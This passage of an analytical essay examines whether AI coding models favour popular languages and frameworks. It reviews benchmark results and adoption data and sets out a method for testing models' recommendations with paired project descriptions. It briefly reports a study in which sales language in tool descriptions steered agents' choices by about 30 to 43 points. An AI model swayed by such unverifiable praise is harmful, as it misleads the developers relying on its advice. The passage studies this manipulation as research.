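| Racket | 450 | 20.8% | 17.1% |

Models did much worse in Erlang and Racket. Most of the failed programs in these languages did not compile, meaning the computer could not translate them into a form it can run. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2,824 of the 3,011 Erlang programs did not compile.

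Among the other seven languages, popularity matters much less. Python has nearly five times as many repositories as Rust, but DeepSeek-V3's success rate was only 9 points higher in Python. It also did better in Go and Rust than in C, which is about as common. For this model, the benefit of more text seems to level off between 1,200 and 38,000 repositories. A new language would have to reach that point to get good AI support, but would not have to catch up with Python.

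Gu and colleagues obscure this pattern by grouping Go and Rust with Erlang and Racket as "less popular" languages. They also report group gaps larger than their data support. Every language was tested on the same 3,011 problems, so the average gap per problem must equal the difference between the average pass rates, which readers can calculate from the paper's results. The table compares the reported gaps with those calculated from the pass rates, in percentage points. All gaps are relative to the average for Python, C++, C, Java and JavaScript.

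| Model | Reported gap | Calculated gap | Go and Rust only | Erlang and Racket only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.8 | 28.0 | 2.3 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.3 | 35.6 | 14.6 | 56.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.5 | 31.6 | 7.8 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.1 | 26.0 | 11.0 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-Turbo | 28.9 | 22.4 | 14.3 | 30.4 |

The paper also reports gaps of up to 95 points on hard problems, which cannot be right because it puts the top models' success on those problems at no more than 63%, even in popular languages.

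The large gaps for Erlang and Racket probably have several causes. LeetCode problems have many published solutions in Python and Java, which a model may partly remember, so the gap could be smaller on a company's own code. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of the problems in Erlang, although 765 of them were easy, which suggests that its answers may also have failed to match the format LeetCode expects. Scarce training text is still the most likely main cause, but two rare languages are too few to show how quickly support improves as text accumulates.

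### Web frameworks

Gu and colleagues also had coding tools build 17 ordinary applications, including a meeting-room booking system, with each of six combinations of web technologies. The tools were Cursor and CodeBuddy, both using Claude Sonnet 4, and GitHub Copilot, using GPT-5. The experimenter wrote no code and only passed error messages back to the tool until the application worked or the attempts ran out.

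Applications built with Vue and Spring Boot, React and Express, or Django usually worked within three attempts. Those built with Svelte and FastAPI or SolidJS and Actix Web often needed more than five attempts or never worked.

Popularity doesn't fully explain this ranking. By the paper's count, FastAPI has more GitHub stars than Django or Spring Boot, and Svelte has more than 84,000, so the combination of FastAPI and Svelte is not obscure. The prompts also differed. The Django prompt let the tool pick any modern JavaScript framework for the user interface, while the other prompts specified one.

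The researchers compared three combinations in each of eight further tasks. They report that mainstream combinations needed one or two rounds of correction, while niche ones needed five to ten. They label the mainstream combinations "A" in these results, but in the printed prompts option A is Rust for one task and Elixir, a rare language, for another. Readers can't rely on the comparison without knowing which labels the researchers used in their analysis.

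The paper also says that models "disproportionately favored Python- and JavaScript-based solutions" even where Go or Rust was more suitable. The experiments can't support that claim, because every prompt named the technologies, and the prompts for the eight further tasks added "must use exactly this". The framework tests measure how often models succeed with a given tool, not which tool they would choose.

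### One application in twelve setups

A newer test, reported by the web developer Lawson (2026) in *The AI cost of JavaScript frameworks*, found much smaller differences. Lawson had Claude Opus 5.5 build the same small Pokémon catalogue in twelve ways, usually five times each. Lawson gave the agents a specification and tests that the finished application had to pass, and offered them each framework's official helper tools where these existed.

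The table gives the median, lowest and highest cost of a run for eight of the twelve, at Anthropic's developer prices. The build times come from KIberblick's German summary of the test, *Welches Framework der Agent am günstigsten baut* (2026).

| Setup | Median cost | Range | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hono with htmx | $2.67 | $2.23–3.19 | 8.6 |
| No framework | $2.98 | $2.24–3.37 | 10.1 |
| Next.js | $3.14 | $2.58–4.13 | 10.9 |
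| SolidStart | $3.79 | $2.84–4.81 | 11.2 |
| React Router | $3.81 | $2.82–3.97 | 12.5 |
| SvelteKit | $4.28 | $3.59–4.65 | 10.8 |
| Gracile with Lit | $4.65 | $3.92–5.07 | 12.1 |
| Angular | $4.97 | $3.19–6.82 | 17.2 |

A tool's design can matter more than its popularity. The cheapest setup combined two small tools, Hono for the server and htmx for updating pages. The most expensive was Angular, a framework that Google has maintained for years and that large companies use widely. It cost almost twice as much, and two of its runs failed to produce a working application. Lawson attributes the higher cost to Angular needing more code, about 2,000 lines compared with nearly 1,400 for Hono.

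Unfamiliarity did raise the cost. SvelteKit 3 was probably too new to be in Opus 5.5's training text, and the agents read its migration guide in every run. For Gracile, a little-known framework, they downloaded the source code or read the installed copy. Both setups worked, but each cost a dollar or two more than the cheapest one.

This penalty is much smaller than in the tests by Gu and colleagues, where rare combinations often failed completely. Opus 5.5 is far stronger than any model they used, and it could look up missing information. All twelve setups also use JavaScript, so most of what the model had learned about one applied to the others, which would not be the case with Erlang. The official helper tools can't explain much of the difference, because the agents hardly used them. KIberblick reports that no agent called Nuxt's helper and only one in five read the instructions for Next.js.

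Lawson stresses that the results vary a lot by chance, and the middle of the ranking is unreliable. The catalogue is also a small site with little interaction. A 20% or 30% difference in cost could add up on a large application that an agent changes every day for years, and nobody has shown that the ranking would stay the same there.

### What adoption data can show

If the loop is strong, popular tools should be gaining users faster than they would have without AI. Usage figures alone are not enough to test this, because popular tools often grow for other reasons.

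Amplifying's *Frameworks* (2026) tracks which frameworks appear in pull requests by coding agents. In three weeks of May and June 2026, only 6.8% of the sampled requests matched one of its 22 frameworks. React accounted for 22% of those, and Next.js, which builds on React, for another 13%. Most of the projects using React had probably chosen it before an agent worked on them, so these shares are weak evidence of AI's effect on its popularity.

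GitHub's *Octoverse* report for 2025 found that TypeScript had overtaken Python and JavaScript that August to become the language with the most monthly contributors. GitHub suggests that AI helped, because TypeScript's type checks catch many mistakes in generated code. But most large web frameworks had also started to set up new projects in TypeScript by default, which could also explain the rise. If AI did contribute, it helped TypeScript overtake two languages with longer histories and more accumulated text, whereas a feedback loop based only on the amount of text would have favoured Python and JavaScript.

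In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating AI's effect from existing trends. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions on GitHub and followed the same developers over time. As developers used more AI, they also used more new libraries and new combinations of libraries. This counts against the simplest fear, that AI confines each developer to a few familiar tools.

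Greater variety in the libraries each developer uses doesn't rule out a feedback loop that makes popular technologies more popular, because individual variety and overall concentration can rise together. Suppose ten developers each use a different charting library, and AI introduces nine of them to Matplotlib, which the tenth already uses. Those nine now use two libraries instead of one, while Matplotlib's share of all use rises from 10% to more than half.

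A better study would compare similar tools that differ in how well models know them, such as libraries released shortly before and shortly after the knowledge cut-offs of widely used models. If AI support drives adoption, the earlier group should grow faster once those models come out, and the difference should shrink when newer models learn the later group. vale.rocks suggests comparing changes in the instructions in AI products with downloads of the packages those instructions name, but warns that other influences may hide any effect. Downloads have also become harder to interpret because agents install packages repeatedly as they set up and test projects, so a rise could come from more machines running the same few projects.

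### Cursor's move from Solid to React

The clearest example of a company citing AI support as a reason to change frameworks is the maker of Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August 2026 and renamed Grok Build. Cursor's interface used Solid (also called SolidJS), a smaller rival to React.

Lin first mentioned the switch from Solid to React in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, as one of several experiments with agents that work for weeks. The agents took over three weeks to convert the code, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed Cursor's automatic checks but still needed careful review. Lin gave no reason for choosing React.

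The reasons for the migration came out in August 2026, about seven months after it happened, when Cursor engineer Lauren Tan confirmed it. The Bytes newsletter *Cursor dumps Solid, birthday ruined* reports that Tan mentioned performance problems that developers can easily cause with signals, the mechanism Solid uses to update a page. It presents the other reason, that coding agents do better with React, as the main one. Another newsletter, Import React, also gave agents as the reason in its headline.

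This supports the third step of the loop, in which developers choose a tool because models handle it well. But Cursor is only one company, and an unusual one, because its business is coding agents and Tan used to work on React's core team. The problems with signals would be a reason to leave Solid even without AI. Cursor also hasn't published a comparison of agents working in the two frameworks. In Lawson's test, SolidStart and React Router cost almost the same, though results from a small catalogue are a poor guide to a large code editor.

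*Nobody Argued For Your Stack* (Carniato, 2026) is a response from Solid's creator, who has an obvious interest in the matter. Carniato points out that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code had used a migration away from Solid as its example since at least April, months before Cursor explained anything, but can't show where the example came from. The worry is that such text passes on a conclusion without the reasons for it. A model trained on the example learns to treat Solid as something to leave, with no information about which projects should keep it.

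Easy migration could weaken lock-in as well as strengthen it. Carniato notes that agents rewrote Bun, the JavaScript runtime, from Zig to the more popular language Rust in days, and argues that moving from a popular technology to a less popular one has also never been easier. The app builder Lovable (2026), for example, moved 850,000 lines of code from Next.js to the newer TanStack Start, mostly with agents and with one eleven-minute incident. Its main reason was to run its website on its own hosting product. Easy switching lets teams correct a poor choice of framework, but it also lets them follow fashion without much thought.

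### Good for one team, costly for everyone

A single team is often right to choose a tool because AI handles it well. Suppose an older framework scores 8 for a project before counting AI support, and a newer one scores 10. If AI support adds 3 points to the older framework and nothing to the newer one, the older framework scores 11 and is the better choice for the team's project.

Suppose that models would learn the newer framework as well as the older one if 100 teams used it and published their code. The newer framework would then be worth 13 points to every later team. The first 100 teams would lose 1 point each, or 100 in total, but if 1,000 teams followed, they would gain 2 points each, or 2,000 in total. No single team gains from going first, though, so all of them choose the older framework and the improvement never happens. Economists call this an externality, because each team's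 choice affects others in ways that the team has no reason to consider.

Concentrating on one framework hurts everyone only if the newer tool would be better once models were trained on it. Otherwise, it saves effort, because developers can move between companies more easily and volunteers have fewer projects to maintain.

A small framework can also benefit people who never use it. Carniato (2026), in *Solid 2.0*, recalls that relying on signals was an unusual choice when Solid 1.0 came out, and that Angular, Svelte and Vue have since adopted the idea. If poor AI support keeps small frameworks from finding their first users, popular frameworks will have fewer tested ideas to borrow.

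Others can do the early work that would otherwise fall to the first 100 teams. The makers of a framework have the strongest reason to do it, because they gain from every later user. Solid 2.0, which came out in November 2026, includes error reports designed for coding agents and has fewer functions to learn. Good documentation may help even more, as Lawson's agents used the SvelteKit guide without being prompted. Model developers could also add worked examples for promising tools to their training data, though they would then be deciding which tools are promising.

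For a team choosing a technology today, the size of the gap matters more than whether it exists. If a model can't write Erlang that compiles, a team that relies on it has a strong reason to avoid Erlang. But if a better-suited framework adds only a dollar or two to the cost of building a small website, that is no reason to give it up. Newer models readily write Rust, which suggests that the gap can also close well within the life of a project.

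## How to test a model for popularity bias

A team that relies on a model for technical choices can run its own test for popularity bias without access to the model's internals. A good test needs a judgement of which option suits the project, and a contrasting project for which the right answer would be different. Most studies so far lack one or the other.

### Writing pairs of cases

The test uses pairs of project descriptions that differ only in the facts that should change the answer. The office version of the room-booking tool has five developers, no operations staff and 200 users. The public version has six development teams, a platform team that runs services for all of them, and two million customers whose traffic is heavy and uneven. If experts agree that a modular monolith fits the office version and microservices fit the public version, a model that bases its recommendation on fit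 should change it between the two.

Task descriptions should not hint at an answer. Lulla and Zhang plan to have the writer's colleagues check each description for library names and other hints. The writer will then revise it until they find no problems in two consecutive rounds.

A model may change its answer because the wording changed, rather than the facts. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It also changed 14.1% when the researchers merely paraphrased a sentence. Each pair therefore needs a control version that changes about as many words but none of the relevant facts, for instance by replacing "meeting rooms" with "conference rooms".

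The control version has to reword as much of the text as the version with the new facts does, because larger paraphrases have larger effects. In one test by Yang and colleagues, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrase grew from 5% to 60% of the text. If the control version shifts the choice of microservices as much as the new facts do, the test has not shown that the facts had any effect.

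The changed facts in a test for popularity bias should affect the recommendation, unlike the patient's gender in the medical questions. The bad sign is therefore a small effect rather than a large one. A small effect is harder to establish, because a test with too few runs can also miss a real effect.

### Fixing the reference answers

Before anyone runs the model, several experts should rate how well each option fits each case, for example from 0 to 10, and note which facts decided their rating. The options should include adding nothing. Five experts would be a reasonable minimum. They should work separately, without seeing the model's answers, and ideally each should see only one version of a pair, so that they can't infer the intended answer from the contrast.

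The team should keep the individual ratings as well as the average. An average of 6 can mean that all five experts rated an option as mediocre, or that they disagreed about it, with ratings such as 9, 9, 9, 2 and 1. Experts disagree about architecture, as the ten engineers did over the florist's web shop. The team could count errors only on pairs where at least four of five experts agree about both versions, and report the disputed pairs separately. A model that gives mixed answers or asks for more information on a disputed pair isn't wrong.

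Experts can also favour popular technology. Their notes help to detect this by showing whether they chose a technology because "everybody uses it", which is a weaker reason than a fact about the project.

The team should then settle the cases, measures and analysis in writing, and set some cases aside. Wang (2026) did this in *Advertising to Agents*, a study of how two small OpenAI models choose between two listed tools. Wang kept 3 of the 14 kinds of tool sealed until the analysis was final. On the other 11, adding one superlative, such as "world-class", to a tool's description made the smaller model choose that tool 31 percentage points more often. On the sealed 3, no single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect, although that part of the test could reliably detect only effects of about 16 to 26 points or more. Combining four kinds of praise still had a large effect there.

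### Running the cases

Each run should start in a fresh session, since an earlier answer can influence a later one. The team should collect stated recommendations and revealed choices in separate sessions, because asking for a recommendation first can change what the model builds.

The form of the question also affects the result. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models state in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. The two matched much better when models could give a neutral answer to the abstract questions. When models could also answer "depends" in the scenarios, many did so consistently, and the match almost disappeared. When asking a model for its technical preferences, a team can let it answer "it depends" or ask a question, and count those responses as a separate category. To test the model's choices, the agent should have to build something. In *AI Revealed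 Preferences* (2026), twenty models similarly had to carry out the tasks they chose.

To test revealed choices, the project must leave the choice open. Some trials in *Precedent or Intent?* did this by leaving out existing endpoints while keeping the data model and the rest of the set-up. The researchers scored which option the code used separately from whether it worked, and they labelled code that used neither option, or both, as unclassifiable. Using a project like this also answers much of Microsoft's published objection to empty-chat tests. An empty folder is enough to test a choice of architecture.

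One run per case is not enough. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeated the same machine-learning task 52 times with each of six combinations of agent and model, because results vary even when the prompt, data and machine stay the same. To choose the number of runs, a team can use the approximate 95% interval for the difference between two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* runs each:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √( [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n* )

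For shares near 90% and 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 25 points either way with 15 runs per case, 10 points with 100 runs and 5 points with 400.

### Option order and wording

If the prompt lists the options, each should appear equally often in each position, because a fixed order can create an apparent preference for an earlier or a later option. When Wang gave the two OpenAI models identical descriptions of both tools, they chose the first tool 72 percentage points more often than the second. In an earlier exploratory test with two neutral descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first tool only 21% of the time.

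Telling the model that the order is random does not solve this, according to *GYROval* (2026). It is simplest to leave out option letters such as A and B. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), the letters stayed tied to the positions, so the researchers could not tell whether the model was following the letter or the position.

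Order matters less when the facts clearly favour one option. In Wang's study, the smaller model's 72-point gap fell to zero when one tool did not cover the region or language the user needed. *Maya a1* (2026) found that rotating the options changed gemma4-31b's answer on at most 2.4% of simple classification questions. Blankenstein and colleagues saw strong position effects mainly where a model had no strong favourite among the APIs. If reordering the options often changes a model's answer to a case that experts find easy, the model is probably making little use of the facts.

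The test should also vary the wording of the request, with perhaps five phrasings that real developers might use. It should use the same set of phrasings and orders for both versions of a pair.

### A worked example

Suppose a team runs each version of the booking-tool case 100 times. The model recommends microservices in 92 runs of the public version, where they fit, and in 81 runs of the office version, where they don't. It recommends a modular monolith in the other runs. In each version, the experts rate the better option 8 and the other option 4. All these figures are invented.

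The simplest measure is how often the model chooses the popular option when that option is wrong. Here, it chooses microservices in 81% of runs where the monolith fits, but chooses the monolith when microservices fit in only 8% of runs. A model that erred at random would make both errors about equally often, so the imbalance shows a bias towards microservices.

The change between the paired cases is 92 − 81 = 11 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 20. The interval excludes zero, so the model probably responds a little to the changed text. But even 20 points would be a weak response to facts that should reverse the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of model behaviour by editing prompts, counts an edit as having a real effect if the behaviour changes by at least 50 points, and no real effect if it changes by 15 or less. By that standard, the facts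 about the booking tool do not determine this model's advice.

Average loss measures how much the errors matter. The wrong choice loses 4 points of fit, so the expected loss is 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 for the office version and 0.08 × 4 = 0.32 for the public version. The average across the two versions is 1.78.

Entropy measures the variety of the choices:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of runs that choose option *i*. It is 0 bits if the model always makes the same choice and 1 bit if it divides its choices evenly between two options. The table compares the example with three simple strategies.

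| Strategy | Wrong in office version | Change between versions | Average entropy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the example | 81% | 11 points | 0.55 bits | 1.78 |
| Always the better fit | 0% | 100 points | 0 bits | 0 |
| Always microservices | 100% | 0 points | 0 bits | 2 |
| Random choice | 50% | 0 points | 1 bit | 2 |

A model that always recommends microservices has the same entropy as one that always recommends the better fit, even though it ignores the project. Low variety therefore doesn't prove bias. It can even be right across a whole set of projects if one option suits them all. For this reason, Lulla and Zhang did not compare their agents' library choices with an even split, which would assume that every candidate is equally suitable.

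The example also shows that reading the project description helps the model only a little. The model loses 1.78 points on average, compared with 2 points for choosing at random.

To count unneeded additions, a program can first list the libraries that the agent installed or imported. Lulla and Zhang separate libraries that the code uses from those it only imports, and the second group is almost certainly unneeded. For the rest, experts have to decide whether the project needed the component. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* points out that a new library can duplicate something the project already has without breaking anything, so passing tests does not show that the library was needed. The result can be the average number of unneeded components per run.

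### From one pair to popularity

The booking-tool pair can show that a model leans towards microservices, but not that popularity is the cause. The model might favour complicated designs or whatever sounds modern. To separate these explanations, a team needs pairs from many kinds of choice, such as databases, web frameworks and notations, and a measure of popularity fixed in advance. The popular option should be the simpler one in some pairs and the more complicated one in others. Popularity is the likely cause if the model errs towards the more popular option across all these kinds of pairs, and does so more strongly when the gap in popularity is larger.

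The choice formula from the first section can then estimate the influence of fit, *a*, and of popularity, *b*. In the example, the log odds of choosing microservices are log(92/8) = 2.44 for the public version and log(81/19) = 1.45 for the office version. Popularity is the same in both, so the difference of 0.99 comes from fit. The fit advantage of microservices falls by 8 points, from +4 to −4, so *a* is 0.99/8, or about 0.12. Averaging the two log odds cancels the fit terms and leaves 1.95, the pull towards microservices that does not depend on the project. If microservices are 20 times as popular, *b* is 1.95/log 20, or about 0.65.

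That value of *b* is large relative to the very small *a*. The modular monolith would need a lead of 1.95/0.12, or about 16 points, to be chosen half the time, but the experts' scale has only 10 points. With a single pair, *b* also includes every other constant influence, such as list order. Given many pairs, a statistical program can estimate *a* and *b* together and add terms for the other influences.

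When a test has many pairs, the uncertainty interval should account for variation between pairs as well as between runs. In Wang's exploratory study, the interval for the effect of sales language was 31 to 35 points above an even split when it accounted only for variation between trials, and 24 to 40 points when it also accounted for variation between kinds of tool. Once each case has a few dozen runs, adding pairs is usually more useful than adding runs.

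### Hiding the name

Replacing product names with neutral descriptions tests whether the name itself influences the choice. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested three models by having them recommend one of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same price, rating and ingredients, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But when an invented brand had clearly better specifications, they chose the real one in fewer than 5% of trials.

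The name therefore worked mainly as a tiebreaker. A test with only equal options would have shown it dominating completely, although users lose nothing when the options are equal. To measure the name's effect, Chu and Hou gradually improved the invented product until the models chose it half the time. Overall, a lead of 0.075 stars in the average rating was enough, though Claude Sonnet was much harder to shift than the other two models. A team can test software recommendations the same way, for example by gradually lowering the price of the less popular database.

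Models may favour familiar names without favouring the most popular ones. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, had four models rank five product pages, and changed only the names on one of them. The page ranked 0.44 positions higher under its real brand than under an invented one. But among other real brands, a better-known name did not help significantly more than a lesser-known one. A test of software recommendations should therefore include at least three names for the same description: a very popular product, a known but less popular one, and an invented one.

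A masked description may still reveal the product. When Monaco and colleagues asked models to identify the brand behind a masked page, the models were right 38% of the time. A team should run the same check and report the results with and without the products that models recognise. Masking is least useful for architectural styles, because any clear description of microservices is easy to recognise.

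A product's name can also convey relevant information, such as a database's twenty-year record of reliability. Masking the name can therefore remove a good reason to recommend the product, so the masked description should state the product's age, support, documentation and supply of experienced developers. If masking the name still changes the recommendations, that is better evidence of bias.

To test a model's revealed choices, a team could put two copies of one library in a private package collection, one under its real name and one under an invented name. Both copies would need the same documentation, including a statement that the same people maintain them, because otherwise avoiding the unknown copy would be sensible caution. Since the code is identical, the name would then have to be the cause of any preference for the real one.

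### Ruling out other causes

Each of the main rival explanations predicts a different result when the team changes one condition.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | Include pairs where the popular option is newer and pairs where it is older | Errors follow age, not popularity |
| Vendor instructions | Run the model with and without the product's built-in instructions | The preference appears only with the instructions |
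| Search results | Turn web search on and off, and save the pages the model reads | The preference appears only with search, or follows the pages |
| List order | Rotate the options | The choice follows the position |
| Ease of implementation | Tell the agent to build with each option in turn | The agent fails, or spends far more, with the less popular option |

A preference can have several causes, and popularity can act through some of them. For instance, a search engine may rank popular products first. Monaco and colleagues compared three systems' answers with and without web search, measuring a brand's popularity by the number of Google searches for its name. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it. Web search therefore neither caused nor reduced the preference. However, Gemini searched in only 44%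 of the runs where it could have, and GPT sometimes included a brand's name in its first query, before it had any search results.

The pages a model reads may also contain advertising. In Wang's study, adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description made both models choose it about 43 percentage points more often, even though none of the praise could be checked. If a search-enabled agent favours a popular product, the team should repeat some runs with the sales language removed from the saved pages.

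Ease of implementation can be part of fit, so the experts should see how well the agent does with each option and revise their ratings if necessary. If the agent does equally well with both, ease of implementation doesn't justify the worse choice.

A model can also fail because it misreads a constraint. One of Wang's tasks involved a 300 MB file, and the two tools had limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. Even without praise, the smaller model chose the tool with the 5 MB limit in half the trials. To check for this, a team can ask in a separate session whether each option meets each stated need. If the model answers correctly there but still chooses the unsuitable option, the problem is in how it chooses.

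### When another model scores the answers

Thousands of written recommendations are too many to read by hand, so teams often use a second model to classify them. The second model should only identify which option each answer recommends. If it also judged whether the recommendation was suitable, it could have the same bias that the team is testing for.

Even a simple classification introduces errors. Let sensitivity be the share of microservices recommendations that the judge correctly labels as such, and specificity the share of other answers that it correctly labels as something else. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction:

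true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the judge in the booking example would on average report microservices in 85.2% of answers for the public version and 78.6% for the office version. The difference between versions would shrink from 11 points to 6.6, so the model would look less responsive to the facts than it is. The correction restores the original figures. For the office version, it gives (0.786 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.81.

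People have to label a sample of answers to estimate the two error rates, and the final interval has to include the uncertainty in those estimates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) warns that intervals which ignore the judge's errors are too narrow. With 100 judged answers and 200 labelled by people, half of which recommend microservices, the formula by Lee and colleagues gives an interval of about 16 points either side of the 81%. Reading the 100 answers by hand would narrow that to about 8 points either side, so a judge this inaccurate is worth using only for a much larger test.

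The correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both versions of a pair. The labelled sample should include both versions because the judge's accuracy may differ between them, for instance if answers about the office version discuss both architectures at length before choosing one. People make labelling errors too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how these affect the judge's estimated error rates. Two people should therefore label each answer in the sample and resolve any disagreements.

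### Checking a single recommendation

A developer with one recommendation to judge doesn't need the whole procedure. A shorter check takes a few minutes:

1. Ask the model which facts about the project would reverse its recommendation.
2. Change those facts in the original request and submit it in a new session, about five times.
3. Do the same with a fact that, in the developer's own view, should reverse the answer.

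The new sessions are essential because models are poor at predicting their own answers. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict such things as whether a person earns over $50,000, then asked them what change in the facts would reverse each prediction. On the income task, 97% of the suggested changes worked, but they were often much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the suggestions reversed the prediction.

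*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses the same sequence, in which the model answers, proposes a change and answers again. In one variant, the model first identifies the main reasons for its answer. Asking for these reasons is also useful when testing technical advice.

Suppose the model recommends microservices for the office booking tool, but a modular monolith for teams of fewer than ten developers with no operations staff. The request already specifies five developers and no operations staff, so the recommendation contradicts the model's own criterion. If the model instead recommends a monolith for fewer than 100 users, the developer can change the number of users in the request from 200 to 50 and ask again. If the model still recommends microservices in all five runs, the number of users probably has little influence on the answer, although five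 runs can't rule out a different recommendation as often as 45% of the time.

If the recommendation changes, it depends at least partly on the project. The developer still has to judge whether the recommendation changes at a sensible point, since an office tool with 200 users hardly needs microservices more than one with 50.
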